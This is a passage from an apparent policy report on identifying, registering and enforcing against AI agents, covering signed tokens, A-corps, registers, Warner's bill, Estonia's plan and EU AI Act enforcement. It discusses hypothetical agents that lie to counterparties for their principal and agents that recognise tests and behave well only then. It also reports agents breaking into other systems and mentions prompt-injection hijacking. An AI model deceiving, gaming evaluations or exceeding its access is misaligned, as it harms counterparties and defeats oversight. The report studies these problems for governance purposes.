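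2. The retailer signs a token, a short digital permission slip. It allows this agent to order from certain suppliers until Friday, up to €20,000 in total, and requires a human to confirm any order above €5,000.
3. The agent starts a helper and gives it a narrower token, good for asking prices but not for buying. A helper's token can never permit more than its parent's.
4. The agent sends its order with the token. The wholesaler's software checks every signature in the chain, the expiry date, and whether the order falls within the limits. It refuses anything that no permission covers.
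5. The software checks that the retailer has not revoked the token. In Racioppi's design it also refuses if its own list of revocations is out of date.
6. The software logs the order and the decision. Each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, so a later change to an old entry shows up.

The wholesaler doesn't need to know whether it is dealing with the same copy as yesterday. If something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the tokens to the master key and then to the retailer. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it gives the law thin identity without settling how to count AIs. Arbel and colleagues would go further and require each master key to belong to a registered, company-like entity with human owners.

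The scheme would not have stopped the fraud because, like the API limits discussed earlier, it checks the order but not the message that comes with it. Racioppi concedes that his constraints limit an agent's authority but cannot supply judgment. The wholesaler could have caught this lie by insisting on a guarantee signed by the bank, but nobody can demand a signature for every factual statement in a negotiation. The scheme would help afterwards if the message went through the same logged channel, because the retailer could then hardly deny that the agent was its own.

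The basic technology is old. Companies already give employees different permissions in the messaging service Slack, and banks secure transfers with similar keys. The version for agents is less mature. Racioppi describes a system still under construction, with a plan for measuring its performance but no results. A dishonest operator could also suppress entries in its log before the next outside timestamp fixes them in place.

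### What a credential about test results would prove

A credential can record what somebody has found out about an agent, whereas a token specifies what the agent may do. O'Keefe and colleagues would like agents to carry proof of how they did on tests of law-following. For example, a testing laboratory could issue a credential showing that version 4 of a particular purchasing agent passed a named test on 3 March.

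The signature would prove that the laboratory issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent presenting the credential is the one the laboratory tested. Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an ID: changing it in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections protect against changes in transit, and signatures protect against forgery. A genuine credential still has a valid signature when it is attached to the wrong agent, so the system also needs a technical link between the credential and the outputs of one particular agent.

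Even then, the credential only proves that the agent's system once passed a test. The agent may have recognised that it was being tested. The company that deployed it may since have changed the prompt or added tools, or an attacker may have hijacked it through instructions on a web page (prompt injection). Compliance may also vary with the agent's surroundings, as it did in the procurement experiments, and a laboratory cannot fix those in advance. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should contain only claims that somebody can feasibly know, and they doubt that anyone can yet usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. By that standard, a certificate could state that an agent passed a particular test in a particular configuration, but not that it is law-following.

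Information with a valid signature may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An ID that linked to that card would have led to an authentic description of an older version. They suggest regular audits of the contents of IDs. A credential for law-following should probably also expire quickly, and lapse whenever someone changes the model, prompt or tools.

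Certifiers may also fail to test what they certify. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The same could easily happen with agents, since a developer selling an agent that would break the law for its user has more use for a reassuring credential than one whose agent already has a good reputation. The proposed remedy is to supervise the certifiers and make them publish how they test.

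A credential is weak evidence that an agent is law-following. It would be more useful for the other things an enforcer has to prove. A serious outside test would count in a developer's favour under a reasonable care standard. If the standard is knowledge, a business that kept using an agent after the tester publicly revoked its credential would have trouble claiming ignorance.

### How agents identify themselves now

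Few agents have an identity that others can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documentation for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or outsiders, that the agent is an AI. Seven publish a stable name and a range of internet addresses by which websites can recognise them. Six use browser details like Chrome's and home or local internet connections, so that their visits look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and websites can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes.

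These figures are nearly a year old and come from documents and correspondence, not from tests of how the agents behave, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more in practice than their documentation shows. ChatGPT Agent's signature lets a shop verify that a request came from OpenAI's product, but not which customer sent it. An investigator would still need OpenAI's records to identify the customer.

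Developers have reasons not to identify their agents clearly. Staufer and colleagues note that the maker of the agent Browser Use advertises the agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and may ignore a site's instructions to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that, because of liability, everyone who builds or uses an agent would, other things equal, prefer its acts to be hard to trace. Voluntary identification will therefore probably be least common among the agents that enforcers most want to find.

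The law requires much less than the proposals would. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but not that they know which system it is or whose it is. Verifiable identifiers, tokens and credentials for agents are voluntary where they exist, and work on common standards is at an early stage.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices in a July draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its contributors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity firm Okta. The draft applies existing standards for identifying running software, and OAuth 2.0, which lets a service grant a program limited access without receiving the user's password. It defines no new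 protocol. According to the IETF record, a working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. The July draft was meant to be informational, so it would have guided developers without binding them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on questions such as how to audit agents and make their actions hard to deny later. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description as still to come. In a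 post based on the comments, NIST observes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. This is mildly encouraging, because it means that some solutions already exist.

These projects concern who an agent is and what it may access. They could supply most of the leverage described above, but a credential showing that an agent follows the law would need a separate agreement on what to test.

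### What can go wrong

Someone who steals a private key can produce valid signatures. The main defence is to keep the master key away from working agents and give them only tokens with narrow permissions that expire soon. The owner can then revoke a stolen token without disturbing the rest. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) would also tie identities to keys inside security chips, where nobody can extract or copy them. Some thefts will succeed anyway, and Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. They conclude that an ID should probably never be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. A court should hear a retailer's claim that its key was stolen, and might reasonably ask when the retailer revoked it.

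One person could create thousands of agents with separate IDs, for example to manipulate a vote or a rating. Drake's chips make this expensive, because each top-tier identity would require its own device. Agents without a chip could still join at a lower level of trust. The proposal is one person's draft and expires on 31 October 2026. It accommodates human operators but does not require them, so an agent could have a permanent, hard-to-forge identity and nobody to answer for it. This is a serious drawback for enforcement, because a law-following mandate would need the human link even more than the chip.

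**Borrowed human logins.** When an agent works through its user's own account, the service's records attribute everything to the user. If the user later blames the agent, the service may be unable to tell which of them acted. Separate tokens for agents solve this if agents use them. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channel into a service, with simpler pages and higher traffic limits, to give honest users a reason to choose it. They warned in 2025 that this incentive would weaken as agents learned to handle ordinary websites, and all five browser agents in the Index can already click and type on web pages.

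**Lent identities.** A properly identified agent can buy something and pass it on to another that could not have bought it itself, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. The risk to the lender's reputation may discourage this, but Chan and colleagues offer no reliable way to prevent it.

An agent's ID can expose its user even without naming them, because the times and details of the agent's activities may be enough to identify them. Businesses could follow an agent from site to site, as they now follow people with cookies, and attackers could pick out the agents of rich users. One remedy is to disclose only what the other side needs to know, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent. Another is to have a trusted intermediary hold the person's identity and release it for a legal claim or a criminal investigation, as internet providers do now. But the intermediary's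 database would be worth stealing, and a government could abuse its access to it.

Partly for these reasons, Chan and colleagues in 2024 recommended only limited experiments with IDs, focused on settings such as large payments and contact with humans. Agents without IDs could still use services. This approach would spare most users from surveillance, but it would probably have missed the agents in the homeowner's case, which were only probing routers.

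## Registering agents and their providers

An identifier helps an investigator only if somebody has recorded what it refers to. A register provides that record. It is an official or recognised list of agents, models or their providers, with the facts the law requires about each. Governments already keep many registers of other kinds. In the United States, companies must register medical devices with the Food and Drug Administration, pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency and offerings of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

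Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI needs similar treatment because a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. Older AI systems were fairly easy to see. A bank's credit-scoring software, for example, did one job inside a company that regulators already supervised. A general-purpose model is harder to see because it can end up in almost any product, even its developer cannot fully predict what it will do, and most knowledge about it is a trade secret. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but the most advanced models run on their developers' servers. Hadfield notes that the United States has no register specifically for AI, while China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. In both the United States and the EU, a general register of agents is still a proposal.

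### Models, agents and principals

A legislature first has to decide what goes on the list. Hadfield proposes two registers, because regulators and courts need different information.

Regulators would get a register of frontier models. Gillian Hadfield first proposed it with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023, with a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. The threshold marked the limit of the government's knowledge, and they expected it to change. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that size. A developer would have to register a model above the threshold before deploying it in the country, but the model would not have to pass any test. The developer would report the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks.

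The register of agents would help people who deal with an agent find someone to sue. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent would have to sign contracts with suppliers, book warehouse space and perhaps hire people. An unpaid supplier would need a name and address for the legal papers. Companies register an address and someone to accept lawsuits, so nobody has to track down their shareholders. If a legislature made users or developers strictly liable for their agents, each agent would need a public link to the liable party. If it let agents own property and be sued themselves, the register would also have to record each agent's assets.

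The most workable unit to register under a law-following mandate is probably the product, such as a particular version of a company's purchasing agent together with the model it runs on. The seller would register the product and update the entry after each important change. Signed tokens could then link short-lived copies to that entry. A model register would identify the company that trained the model but would not cover the system prompt. Listing every running agent is impractical because some last only seconds, and listing every principal would include millions of ordinary users for little benefit.

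### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues avoid counting agents by instead registering "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which are legal entities that people own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a change of ownership takes effect only when someone records it publicly.

An AI acts for the A-corp if it holds the A-corp's private key or a token made with that key. The A-corp is then liable for what the AI does. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted far outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise any separate agent inside it. In the homeowner's case, the small Qwen agents that probed the routers would still have vanished, but the A-corp they worked for would exist and have assets that a court could seize.

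Those assets are also supposed to solve the problem of thick identity, which is working out which AIs belong together. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. An AI that manages an A-corp would therefore share its keys only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the assets or commit crimes for which the A-corp would be held liable. Careless A-corps would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue fairly coherent goals and to respond to penalties as a company does. This prediction is theoretical, and it depends on agents having few ways to obtain computing power outside an A-corp.

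They expect most A-corps to obey the law even if none of the AIs inside cares about it, because breaking the law costs money. An AI henchman reasons the same way, so the A-corp only makes liability effective against AIs. A state that adopted it would still need a separate mandate if it wanted law-following agents.

The liability could also be small. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit partly because it would encourage people to register, and partly because punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. However, an owner could put in very little money, or take the profits out before anyone sues. Courts can already "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay personally if they have underfunded a company or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues propose that courts do this more readily with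 A-corps, and drop limited liability altogether if it works badly in practice.

### Three tiers and a bond

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, has a more direct answer to the problem of defendants who cannot pay. He proposes three tiers of registration:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and protections that make registering worthwhile. Limited liability is the main incentive, and courts could again pierce the veil.
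- Full registration also requires a surety bond and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, often an insurer, to pay claims up to a fixed amount if the registrant does not. If the retailer's purchasing agent in the fraud example had a €50,000 bond, the wholesaler could claim on it even though the retailer is insolvent. The surety would then have to try to recover the money from the retailer, and would probably get little back. It would therefore have a reason to check the retailer's accounts and the agent's test results before issuing a bond, and to charge more for an agent that seemed likely to break the law. Werbach hopes that registration would supply the information for this kind of insurance market. The doubts about cyber insurance apply here too.

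Werbach would have registrants post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when certain conditions hold. The terms for disputes would go into a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. A program can easily check whether a payment arrived by Friday, but a court or arbitrator would usually have to decide whether an agent lied about a bank guarantee. Arbel and colleagues would rather avoid blockchains because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without governments, whereas an A-corp register exists to show the government who is responsible.

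| | Hadfield | Werbach | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Frontier models and, separately, agents | Agents | Legal entities that AIs run |
| Who pays for harm | Whoever the legislature makes liable | A surety, at the top tier | The A-corp, from its own assets |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Designed to work without a mandate | Eventually, for agents that deal with the public |
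| Main threat to a wrongdoer | Suspension | Claims on the bond and loss of legal protection | Loss of assets or dissolution |

### What to disclose, and to whom

A single public list of agents cannot serve both the businesses that deal with them and the authorities that investigate them. A wholesaler about to ship goods needs to know quickly whether an agent's registration is valid and who is responsible if the agent breaks an agreement. An authority investigating whether an agent may be willing to break the law for its principal needs test results and system prompts, which the company behind the agent will not want its competitors to read.

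Hadfield would keep the entries for models confidential to the government, much like tax returns, and make those for agents public. Developers would face penalties for false or incomplete entries. She hopes the officials who read the entries would build the expertise governments now lack.

The A-corp register would publish each entity's public keys and could also list limits on its agents, such as a $10,000 cap on what one agent may commit the A-corp to and the date its authority ends. A seller's software could check the keys and limits in a fraction of a second. Arbel and colleagues are less clear about whether the public could see who is behind an A-corp. They want the A-corp to tie an AI's acts publicly to known humans, but they also compare it to a credit card, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows whose it is. A legislature would have to choose between publishing the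 owners' names, which lets a victim sue immediately, and sealing them until a court or investigator asks, which protects people who use agents for private matters.

For a law-following mandate, the confidential part of an entry could contain the system prompt and the results of any law-following tests. This would be useful evidence later, because a developer that had reported bad results could not claim ignorance of them. Concealing bad results would be a separate offence, and much easier to prove than supplying a henchman.

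### Voluntary or compulsory registration

Werbach's scheme would rely on rewards. He argues that legal protection and insurance could sustain it without government mandates. This might work reasonably well for trade on credit, where sellers want somebody they can sue and may refuse to deal with an unregistered agent.

Arbel and colleagues agree that some people would demand registered agents but do not think this demand would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no say in whether its AI was registered. A deceptive agent can claim a registration it does not have. Money launderers and their customers prefer anonymity, and many respectable businesses would rather not ask whether an agent is registered, because checking costs money and they cannot easily be blamed for what they did not know.

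A purely voluntary register can't adequately enforce a mandate, because agents can affect people who never agreed to deal with them, such as the pedestrian or, in the homeowner's case, the defence contractor whose network the agents used. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for AIs that take public-facing actions, perhaps starting with finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Werbach's tiers could still be useful within a compulsory scheme. Every covered agent would need the basic tier, and the legal protections would attract some to the higher tiers.

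### Suspending a registration

Both Hadfield and the A-corp's designers would penalise businesses that deal with unregistered AIs. If buyers have to check that a model's registration is valid, the government can halt the model's use by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". In her example, one developer reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for, and the government quickly suspends registrations to stop deployment. An authority could also revoke an agent's registration because of how its developer trained it or because it broke the law, and the agent would then lose most of its commercial value. These powers would suit a law-following mandate because an authority with worrying but incomplete evidence could stop an agent from doing business while the authority ran more tests.

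Suspension works only if somebody checks the register. A later suspension will not affect buyers who check only when they sign a contract, so Hadfield suggests that software might check the register every time it calls a model. She leaves open whether a business must check when it downloads an open-weight model and runs it for its own purposes. Suspension also does not delete an agent, so one that is probing routers can continue because it needs no one's cooperation.

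The scope of a suspension also matters. Suspending a model stops every agent that runs on it, including law-following ones and perhaps some that hospitals depend on. Suspending a provider stops all its products. Suspending one product harms bystanders least, but the provider may try to register almost the same agent under another name. An authority would probably need all three powers, and a rule that a suspension covers close copies. Mistakenly suspending a popular model could do a lot of damage within minutes, so the statute should specify who may order a suspension and how soon the company gets a hearing. Hospitals and similar users should perhaps get time to switch to another model.

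### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act comes closest of any bill before the US Congress to creating an agent register. Senator Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate commerce committee. It is largely a competition bill. It would require platforms with more than 50 million American users to admit, on fair terms, agents that people choose to shop, post or change settings for them. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency.

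Under the June U.S. Senate discussion draft, which the introduced bill builds on, a provider registers before its agents use a platform's special interface, and the FTC may accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not specify whether the agents may operate in the meantime. A certificate creates a presumption that the provider complies. A certifier may not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could still get all its revenue from the industry as a whole.

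Registered agents must protect users' data, keep real-time records of what they do, and avoid acting against the user's interests or instructions. The FTC can deregister a provider that violates these duties. It is unclear how many violations by an agent this would take. One clause covers a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, while another attributes only "a pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. After deregistration, the provider's agents could no longer lawfully use the interface, and platforms could block them but would not have to. Fines could be very large, since the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

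The bill would do less for a law-following mandate than its register suggests, because agents would owe their duties mainly to their users. The draft does require agents to act with ordinary prudence, which might cover the purchasing agent's lie about a bank guarantee, and it lets platforms exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. But the register would list providers, so the wholesaler could not identify the agent it had dealt with from the register alone. Providers could also avoid registering, because the bill requires registration only for using the special interface. Agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user do not need that interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address them.

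### Estonia's agent code

Estonia plans to register the link between a person and an agent. The economy ministry explains that online services there have no common way to tell whether they are dealing with a person or the person's agent, what the agent may do, and who is responsible for it (Tähismaa, 2026, in *Ministeerium*). The ministry hopes agents will one day file tax returns or pay bills within set limits.

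Estonia plans to extend its existing systems for digital identity and delegated authority to AI agents, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), which Luukas Ilves wrote in a personal capacity. The state would record an "agent code" for a person in a shared register, and authorities could use it to check whom an agent was acting for. Ilves rejects early headlines claiming that Estonia would give AI legal rights.

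Estonia's government first planned to let both people and companies register agents, with several for each person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will be able to register agents at the start, with one each. This would exclude the retailer's purchasing agent and most other agents that do business for companies.

The IT company Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent in 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that a code does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with the national ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, attackers could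 target the agents instead of the cards. According to Daily Baltic, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft by the deadline, and no ministry had.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November 2026, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a code, but parliament still has to pass it. Cybernetica's objection is strong, because a code that anybody can copy would make it easy to blame the wrong person. The remedy is to tie the code to a private key, as the signature schemes do, and to limit what each agent may sign.

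### The EU database and New York's filings

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will generally require a provider of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public bodies that use such systems will have to register too. Most entries will be public and will include the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a basic description of how it works, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Entries about policing and migration will go into a restricted section, and countries will register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

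The database will help find the company behind a hiring agent. It will not contain the retailer's purchasing agent, because that agent is not high-risk. It also won't work as the kind of off-switch Hadfield proposes, because the Act does not require customers to check an entry before each use. An authority that wants to stop a system must use its ordinary powers over products.

New York will register companies under the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to file a statement identifying the company and its owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This gives the state somebody to question about a model. Like the rest of the Act, the filing duty would not apply to the software firm in the fraud example.

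### Objections to registration

Registration could burden small developers. Hadfield's model register would mostly spare them, because it covers only frontier models and requires information that a well-run developer should have anyway. Agent registers are harder to defend on this point. Warner's draft counts a user who runs an agent for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist who wrote a shopping agent would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface. Self-attestation would help, but an exemption for people who run agents only for themselves would be simpler, at least where the agents handle small sums. Under the A-corp proposal, some expense is considered useful because it discourages people from creating a new entity for every task.

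With a register of principals, the government would also know who uses agents and, if the register recorded each check, roughly what they use them for. This is another reason to link agents to individuals only where the stakes are high, and otherwise to register products and companies.

A register that can do more is a more attractive target. Copying a list of public keys gains an attacker nothing, but an attacker who could change the list might add their own key to somebody else's entry or suspend a competitor's agents. Hadfield's model register would contain trade secrets and descriptions of dangerous capabilities, which foreign intelligence services would want to read. The best protection for these secrets is to keep confidential filings on a separate system and to collect less information. If software consults the register on every call, an outage could also stop a large part of the economy.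 Arbel and colleagues point out that web browsers already check websites' certificates billions of times a day, so the volume is manageable.

A reader of AI Frontiers argued that the law already makes somebody responsible without any new infrastructure, because Article 25 of the EU AI Act can turn other companies into providers. The reader conceded that this covers only high-risk systems. A court can use the rule to decide who is liable only once it knows which company did what. The homeowner's investigators had an agent's name and build number, but nobody would admit to running it. Hadfield makes a similar reply to those who say that the user is obviously responsible. They may be right, but a supplier still has to find the user.

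### Whether a register would last

American experience with company ownership suggests that a register can quickly lose most of its coverage. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, so that investigators could see through shell companies. Filing began in 2024, and the Treasury expected more than 30 million companies to take part. In March 2025, although Congress had not repealed the law, the Treasury used its power to add exemptions and excused every company created in the United States. Only certain foreign companies still had to file. Arbel and colleagues found the exemptions still in place in January 2026.

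Few of the people who had to file with the register defended it. They bore the cost and got nothing in return, and hardly any ordinary transaction depended on their entries, because banks had their own duty to find out who owned their customers. The states' company registers are much more secure, because owners must register their companies to get limited liability and lenders check the registers before extending credit.

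By this measure, Hadfield's confidential register of models would be the most exposed of the three designs, at least until buyers had built the checks into their software. The A-corp and Werbach's higher tiers offer limited liability, and Warner's bill offers access to large platforms, so registrants would lose something if a later government abolished these schemes. But such rewards can also weaken enforcement, since a legislature may have to limit registrants' liability to get them to sign up. Writing the main exemptions into the statute and giving the agency no power to add more would sacrifice less.

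## Detecting and proving a breach by a known company

An authority may know who built, sold and used an agent without knowing that it breaks the law. Nobody has yet had to prove a breach of a law-following mandate. The closest working procedure is in the EU AI Act, which borrows many of its powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on checking products.

### How an authority learns of a problem

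Some signs of a breach come from the companies themselves. Providers of the riskiest models that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a framework for managing risk, and later a report on each model with its test results and safeguards. Both they and providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. This reporting duty is limited because it depends on a causal link between the AI and the harm, and the company itself usually looks for that link. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate an incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement that they report the result. An unpaid wholesaler's loss may not count as a serious incident.

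Other signals come from outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels the AI Office has opened. Anyone can complain about a system the office supervises, people who work with a provider can report it securely, and firms that build on a model can report its provider. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also send the office a formal alert about a model that may pose a risk across the EU.

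Whistleblowers would probably matter most under a law-following mandate. The wholesaler in the fraud example saw one false message, but an engineer at the model company may have seen test results in which the model lied in hundreds of similar deals.

Authorities can also look for breaches without waiting for a tip. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. To test an agent, an official could subscribe as an ordinary customer and give it illegal orders in a staged transaction. If the official instead asked the company for a test copy, the company could prepare a better-behaved version.

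### Which authority acts

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends the office's role to systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT now falls into the latter category because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

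The rule for companies that make both parts has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, for certain systems that police, border agencies and banks provide, and for systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a retailer used an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would investigate OpenAI and a national authority would investigate the retailer. The fraud example involves three separate companies, so the national authority would investigate the software firm and the retailer, and the AI Office would investigate only the model company.

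The law provides some ways to coordinate these investigations. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to decide whether to act, which is a long time for software that its maker may update every week. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office can obtain the information and has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

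### Getting the evidence

Article 75a, which the July amendment added, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. The office can start by asking for information. A company may decline a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. If the office issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer.

In the EU, inspectors can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may need permission from a national court, which may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive but not whether it is necessary. The office can also order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and keep any data needed for the case. An authority investigating an agent should probably issue the order to keep data on the first day, because developers retire models quickly and nobody can repeat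 what the agent did without the exact version, prompt and tools.

For high-risk systems, authorities can demand full access to documentation and to training and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and their other checks have proved insufficient. The retailer's purchasing agent is not high-risk, so a national authority would have to rely on its general power to demand documents and technical information. A law-following mandate would need to extend the stronger powers to every agent it covers. Access to source code may be the least useful of these powers, because an agent's disposition to break the law lies mostly in its model's weights and prompt.

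Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, under separate rules for models, the AI Office can evaluate a model when information requests have not been enough or when the Scientific Panel raises an alert. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access through an API or to the source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

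On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, enforcement of the bans on certain uses of AI began, and the transparency rules took effect. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

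The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) described informal talks on 31 July, two days before the new powers began. Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

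The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a finding against either company.

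It may never reach one, because lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act's exemption for testing before release covers the incidents. The Commission would have a better argument about any model that was already on the market when it escaped, since its provider already had a duty to reduce systemic risk. A law-following mandate should specify whether it applies to testing before release. Developers will often discover in testing that an agent breaks the law, and an authority should at least be able to use those results as evidence about the version customers later receive.

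### What an authority would have to prove

Suppose the authority is investigating the purchasing agent that invented a bank guarantee. The authority has to prove that the agent sent the message, that sending it was unlawful, that the agent's design was at fault, and which company caused the fault. Different evidence helps prove each point.

| To prove | Logs | Repeat tests | Design documents |
|---|---|---|---|
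| The agent acted | Strong evidence, if several parties' copies agree | Show only that it could have | Show which tools it could use |
| The act was unlawful | Show what the agent had read beforehand | Little help | Little help |
| The design was at fault | One example | The best evidence | Show goals, instructions and known failures |
| Who caused it | Show the order of events | Show what happens when one part changes | Show who chose each part |

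The retailer, the model company and the wholesaler may each have a record of the false message. The model company's record is the most useful, because it can show that the model generated the text and that no employee typed it through the agent's account. If the records agree, they are persuasive evidence because the three companies have different interests. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The purchasing agent's makers and users have no such duty. The AI Office has five years to bring a case, so even logs kept for six months may be deleted before it does.

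**Unlawfulness.** The message was false, but fraud also requires something like knowledge that it was false. If the legislature adopts the objective test described earlier, the authority has to show what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have known. It might find in the log that the agent had searched the retailer's files for a guarantee and found none, or that a manager had given it a convincing forgery. The agent's written reasoning may help, but it is not reliable evidence, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. A product-safety authority may know little about fraud, so it would need help from prosecutors or a court ruling.

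### Telling a bad design from a mistake

Even a law-following agent will occasionally break the law, so the authority needs to find out why this one did, which is the hardest part of the case.

The authority can restore the agent to its state just before the message and rerun the deal many times. If the agent lies in 60 of 100 runs, the original lie was not a fluke. If it never lies, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that lies in 1% of such deals still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test deals without lying. If it lies in one deal in a thousand, the authority needs about 3,000 test deals for the same confidence. That many runs may be practical for a short negotiation, but not for an agent whose task takes days and involves other companies' live systems.

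The rate of lying alone also does not distinguish a henchman from a careless agent. An authority could compare two sets of deals that differ only in whether a lie would help the retailer. A careless agent should make false statements at a similar rate in both, while a henchman should lie mainly when a lie would help the retailer. The authority could then tell the agent that the wholesaler always telephones the bank. If the lies largely stop, the agent was probably weighing the risk of being caught.

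This comparison would be good but not conclusive evidence, because profitable deals may also be more complicated and so produce more honest mistakes. A henchman that recognises the test can also behave well throughout. Replaying a real transaction from the logs shows the agent the same documents and messages it saw the first time, which reduces that risk but does not remove it. The statute would also have to set a threshold for unlawful behaviour. Without one, the company's and the authority's experts will dispute whether a rate of 2% is ordinary error or a disposition to break the law.

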